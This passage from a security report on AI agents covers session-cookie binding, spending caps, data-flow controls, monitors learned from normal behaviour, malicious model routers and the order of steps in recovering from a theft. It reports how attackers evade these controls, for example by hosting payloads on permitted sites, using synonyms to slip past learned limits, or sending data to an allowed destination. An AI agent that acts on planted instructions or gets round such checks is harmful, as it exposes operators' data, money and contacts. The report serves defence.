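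Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) do something similar for browser session cookies. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, describes DPoP as protecting OAuth grants and DBSC as protecting session cookies. A model API key is usually neither a grant nor a cookie, so an operator who adopts both DPoP and DBSC still has to protect that key in other ways.

DBSC works in four steps:

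1. When the user logs in, the website asks the browser to start a bound session.
2. The browser creates a pair of keys in the computer's security hardware and sends the public one to the website. Malware can't normally copy the private key out of the hardware.
3. The website issues a cookie that expires quickly, after ten minutes in the example in W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer*.
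4. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back the next request, proves that it still has the private key, and receives a new cookie.

A thief who copies the cookie therefore gets ten minutes at most. This would disrupt much of the trade in stolen sessions, since a cookie would normally have expired long before anyone sold it. This protection might also have prevented the Claude thefts of August 2026, but only if both the website and the victims' browsers had used it.

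Adoption of DBSC grew quickly in 2026. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, announced on 9 April that it was publicly available in Chrome on Windows. By 28 May it was on by default for Google's business and personal accounts, and administrators couldn't turn it off, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Support on Macs began with Chrome 147, but Google is introducing it gradually, according to Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*. Helme's own Mac was in a comparison group for which Google had switched DBSC off.

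Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in theft of the protected sessions but give no figure. The protection also works only on websites that have adopted it and devices with suitable hardware. The W3C explainer estimates that about 60% of Windows users had such hardware and says the share is growing.

A browser that doesn't support device-bound session credentials keeps using an ordinary cookie, so the user may not know that she is unprotected. Chrome can also fall back to an older, long-lived cookie if the website still sets one, according to Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two faults that turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to work.

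#### A bound token in a compromised agent

Binding a token to a key held by the agent stops an attacker from using the token elsewhere, but not through the compromised agent. The agent must be able to prove that it holds the key, so an attacker who controls the agent can make it supply that proof.

W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), acknowledges this limit. Secure hardware may keep the private key from leaving the computer, but any program running as the user can probably still use the hardware to sign with it. Binding still helps because the thief has to keep access to the machine, where the owner may discover the intrusion, and loses the session soon after being removed.

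If malware is already on the computer when the user logs in, it may bind the new session to a key the attacker controls, and the attacker can then keep the session after the user removes the malware. An agent's key may also be easier to copy than a browser's, as it was in the OpenClaw theft that Hudson Rock examined.

### Capping the bill

A spending cap limits the loss from a stolen model API key. In the earlier example, a thief who used $50 worth an hour for three weeks ran up $25,200. With a monthly cap of $500, the key would have stopped working after ten hours:

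$500 ÷ $50 an hour = 10 hours

If the three weeks ran into a new month, he could spend another $500.

The operator should set the spending cap with the model provider, because a thief who controls the gateway can change any limit stored there. Once the thief has used up the money allowed by the cap, the operator's agent will stop too. If each agent has its own key and cap, the others can keep working. For a subscription account, turning off automatic top-ups has much the same effect as a cap.

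A cap on model use doesn't protect messages and files, because a thief with the operator's mail token can copy her mailbox without using the model.

### Limiting where data may go

Suppose the firm lets its agent send customer records only to the firm's accountant and the firm's own Google Drive. If someone gets the agent to try to email the records to a stranger, a rule outside the model can still block the message.

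*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested such a rule on 22 invented actions. It allowed all 14 legitimate actions and blocked all six prohibited ones, but it also allowed two designed to exploit its blind spots. One sent a sensitive line of text to a permitted address, and the rule allowed it because it checked the destination but not the content. The other contained a value that the rule ignored. The sample is too small to give a failure rate, but the weakness is general, since an attacker can also have a folder on an approved service like Google Drive.

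#### Following the data

A stricter method tracks each piece of private data and checks who is about to receive it. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma et al., 2026) presents GAAP, a system that does this. The model writes a plan, and a separate program carries it out. That program labels private data, such as a passport number, and gives the same label to anything the plan derives from it. Before sending any data to an outside party, the program checks whether the user has allowed that party to receive it, and prompts her if she hasn't decided.

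GAAP also keeps a record of earlier disclosures. Suppose the agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in, and the user later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may include the passport number, so GAAP checks whether the friend is allowed to have that number.

The researchers tried seven attacks on a set of 20 tasks. GAAP blocked every attack wherever it applied. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Two other defences, one of which used a second model to judge each action, each let five of the seven succeed on some tasks.

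GAAP protects only confidentiality. It won't stop an agent from deleting a file or paying the wrong bill if the action doesn't disclose private data. It also doesn't protect private data that the user types into a request, so she has to write "my passport number" instead of the number itself and let the program look it up.

#### Learning what is normal

Writing rules by hand takes time, so *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, January 2026) derives them from an agent's ordinary work. It monitors which tools the agent uses, in what order, at what times and with what inputs, then blocks or flags anything that doesn't fit the usual pattern.

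They tested it on two applications, one that researched topics and one that handled computer problems. For each, they created the rules from 60 harmless runs, then tested them on 40 other harmless runs and 10 harmful or misleading ones.

| Application | Violations caught | Harmless runs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 10 of 10 | 5 of 40 |
| Computer support | 8 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
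| Both | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

The system also flagged six other harmless runs, but the researchers counted these separately because in each one the model had made a mistake of its own, such as inventing a file name.

The 90% detection rate is based on only 20 violations. The 10% rejection rate would also cause trouble in practice, because an agent that does 50 jobs a day would have about five legitimate ones interrupted.

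Learned rules can also be too loose. One rule learned from only ten training examples accepted any text. Abaev and colleagues print a sample rule that they say limits an agent to text files in two folders, but its last alternative, as printed, accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces. An operator should therefore read learned rules before relying on them. The method also assumes that no attack occurs during training, since the system would otherwise learn the attacker's behaviour as normal.

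Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, found a related weakness in another system that learns an agent's normal behaviour. Attackers who replaced words with synonyms got past loosely defined limits 18% of the time. Dang concludes that the final protection has to come from exact lists of permitted values for the sensitive parts of a request. Such lists work much better for account numbers than for the text of an email.

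All these controls inspect what the agent does. If a thief copies a token and uses it on his own computer, his requests never reach them. If he controls the gateway, he may be able to turn them off, unless they run on another machine. They therefore defend mainly against planted instructions and the agent's mistakes. To guard against a copied token, the operator needs a limit that the service enforces, such as the list of approved IP addresses that protected Okta from the Drift thieves.

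### Checking commands that come through a router

The safest way to avoid a malicious router is to connect directly to the model provider. An operator who needs a router can run her own, but then she has to keep it secure. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a flaw in LiteLLM, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user of a shared router get the model providers' keys stored in it.

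Liu and colleagues, who found nine of 428 routers tampering with commands, also tested three defences that an operator can use without the provider's help:

- **A policy gate** blocks commands that download from unlisted websites or install unlisted software packages.
- **Response screening** looks for unusual features in each command and flags suspicious ones.
- **An append-only log** records requests and responses in a form that allows additions but no changes.

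*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the results from the full study:

| Defence | Replaced commands | Substituted packages | Tampering only under certain conditions | Harmless commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Response screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | Not applicable |

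The gate's perfect score holds only against attackers who don't know about it. When the researchers designed attacks to evade the gate, for example by placing the malicious program on a permitted website, every attack got through. All the samples were artificial, so the rates may differ on real traffic. The gate's false alarms came from legitimate download sites missing from its list, which an operator could add as she found them.

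Screening is less effective when false alarms are limited. When it could flag only 1% of harmless commands, it caught 43.5% of the replaced commands and almost none of the substituted packages. A substituted package is hard to spot because the command looks ordinary apart from a slightly different package name.

The log does not prevent theft, but it can show afterward which sessions passed through the router and which secrets the router could have read. The operator should remove credentials from the entries before storing them so that they can't be stolen from the log.

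None of the three can prove that a command came from the model. A signature from the model provider could, but it wouldn't stop a router from copying secrets on their way to the provider.

#### Routers in secure hardware

In June 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposed AEGIS, a router whose owner can't read or change the traffic. AEGIS handles messages inside an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The agent's encrypted connection ends there, and the program in the enclave passes each message unchanged to one of a fixed set of providers. The owner can still choose which account to use and charge customers for it.

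The operator needs to know that the enclave is running the right program. Before sending a message, software on her computer requests a signed fingerprint of the enclave's program and compares it with the fingerprint of a version that she or someone she trusts has inspected. If the two differ, the software sends nothing. The program that handles the messages is only 851 lines long, so it is practical to inspect. In a small test with ten planted faults, the coding agent Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

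The researchers tried four kinds of attack: replacing commands, substituting packages, tampering only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them all.

AEGIS added little delay compared with the model calls in the tests, which typically took about a second. For a short request, it added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same forwarding program without the enclave added 3.7, so the protection itself accounted for about 2 milliseconds. Opening a protected session took another 12 milliseconds, once per session. The delay was longer for large requests, reaching 183 milliseconds for one of 4 megabytes.

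Speed is therefore unlikely to prevent adoption. The harder problem is that the router's owner has to install AEGIS, and a dishonest owner won't. AEGIS would still let an honest owner prove what customers now have to take on trust, and a company could refuse to use any router without that proof.

AEGIS doesn't hide the size and timing of messages, and an observer can sometimes use these to reconstruct part of the text. It also relies on an honest model provider and sound hardware. It protects only traffic to the model, so a thief who controls the gateway can read messages before they enter the router.

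### Keeping records the agent can't alter

Separate records are the main defence against a false screen or an edited transcript. The gateway should immediately send each entry to another system, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them.

A thief who takes control of the agent can send false log entries or stop sending them, but he can't remove earlier ones. A sudden gap in the log is a reason to investigate. The services' own records are better evidence of what happened in the accounts, because the agent doesn't write them.

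But records can't stop a payment, so the operator still needs to confirm large ones through an independent channel before the money goes out.

### Do the limits make agents useless?

People use agents because agents can work across accounts, handle unexpected tasks and run without supervision. Tight limits interfere with all three. If an agent can't send email, the operator has to send each reply herself, and if it asks her about every file, it may save her very little time.

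The tests support part of this objection. GAAP completed two fewer of its 20 tasks than the unprotected agent, and did about 10% worse on another set of tasks that required more adaptation. It averaged 188 seconds per task, compared with 28, and running two sets of tests cost $80.78 instead of $28.25. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, the agent still finished its legitimate work whenever a defence blocked an attack, but it finished neither of two harmless uploads that a defence blocked by mistake.

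Limits on an agent's permissions can be tighter for some actions than for others. An agent that answers questions about someone's schedule needs to read a calendar and reply to messages, but it never needs to export the whole address book, create a new API key or add a mailbox rule. Blocking those actions barely inconveniences the operator and takes away some of a thief's most useful options.

Saving the operator's decisions also reduces the burden of answering permission questions. When GAAP stored users' permissions, the number of questions fell from 3.8 to 1.5 per task, and one early task went from 57 questions to seven. Stanley and colleagues expect the number to keep falling as people repeat similar tasks. Fewer questions also improve security by reducing approval fatigue.

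Restricting an agent to a list of permitted recipients works less well when its job is open-ended. A sales agent has to write to strangers, so its operator can't list them all in advance. She can instead limit the data it can access, for instance by giving it the product catalogue and its own mailbox but not her private mail or the full customer database. If a task requires both private data and contact with strangers, she has to supervise the agent more closely or accept more risk.

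### Recovering after a theft

After a theft, the order of the recovery steps matters because some can undo others or destroy evidence. If money is about to leave an account, the operator should first call the bank and the person making the payment. Changing her password on the computer she is using, which may be her first instinct, could give the thief the new password.

1. **Use a clean device.** Malware on the old computer can take over new sessions as well as new passwords, even if the sessions are device-bound. She needs a device that the malware hasn't reached, and she shouldn't copy the agent's files to it.

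2. **Stop the agent.** Replacing credentials at a dozen services may take hours, during which a compromised agent can go on sending messages and changing records. She should disconnect its machine from the network, or suspend it through the hosting company if it runs on a rented server. The agent's own stop button may not work if a thief controls the gateway. She shouldn't erase the machine yet, because it holds evidence. Disconnecting it also doesn't affect tokens that the thief has already copied.

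3. **Revoke grants and sessions as well as passwords.** A new password may leave existing OAuth grants and sessions working. She should start with her main email account, because a thief can use it to reset passwords elsewhere, and then deal with the other accounts, bot tokens and model API keys. She should also remove anything the thief may have added, such as a new key, a linked device or a mailbox rule. Before removing an application or a rule, she should take a screenshot of its details, which may disappear with it.

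4. **Preserve the logs.** She should save the services' records and have someone copy the agent's disk before anyone repairs it. Many services delete old records after a set period. For someone working alone, this comes after revocation because a thief with a working token can take more data in minutes. In a company, two people can do both jobs at once.

5. **Check the agent's memory and configuration.** A false approval or a changed router address can survive every new password. She should check the agent's notes, standing instructions, skills, approval settings and list of permitted senders. This has to follow the copying, because deleting a false note also deletes evidence, and it has to come before she restarts the agent. It's usually safer to rebuild the agent on a clean machine than to search for every change. A backup helps only if it dates from before the break-in, and if nobody knows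 that date, the new agent should start with an empty memory.

6. **Compare the agent's account with the services' records.** The comparison can help show whether the thief used a copied token elsewhere or worked through the agent. It should also produce a list of forged messages, copied files and people affected. It may also reveal an account that she forgot to secure in the third step.

7. **Warn contacts.** The list from the comparison tells her whom to warn and about what. "Ignore the bank details you received on Tuesday" is much more useful to a supplier than a general notice about a security problem. She should call, or write from an account the thief never reached, since he may have sent false reassurances from the old one. If the stolen messages contained a client's passwords or keys, the client has to replace them, because the operator can't revoke access to someone else's systems.
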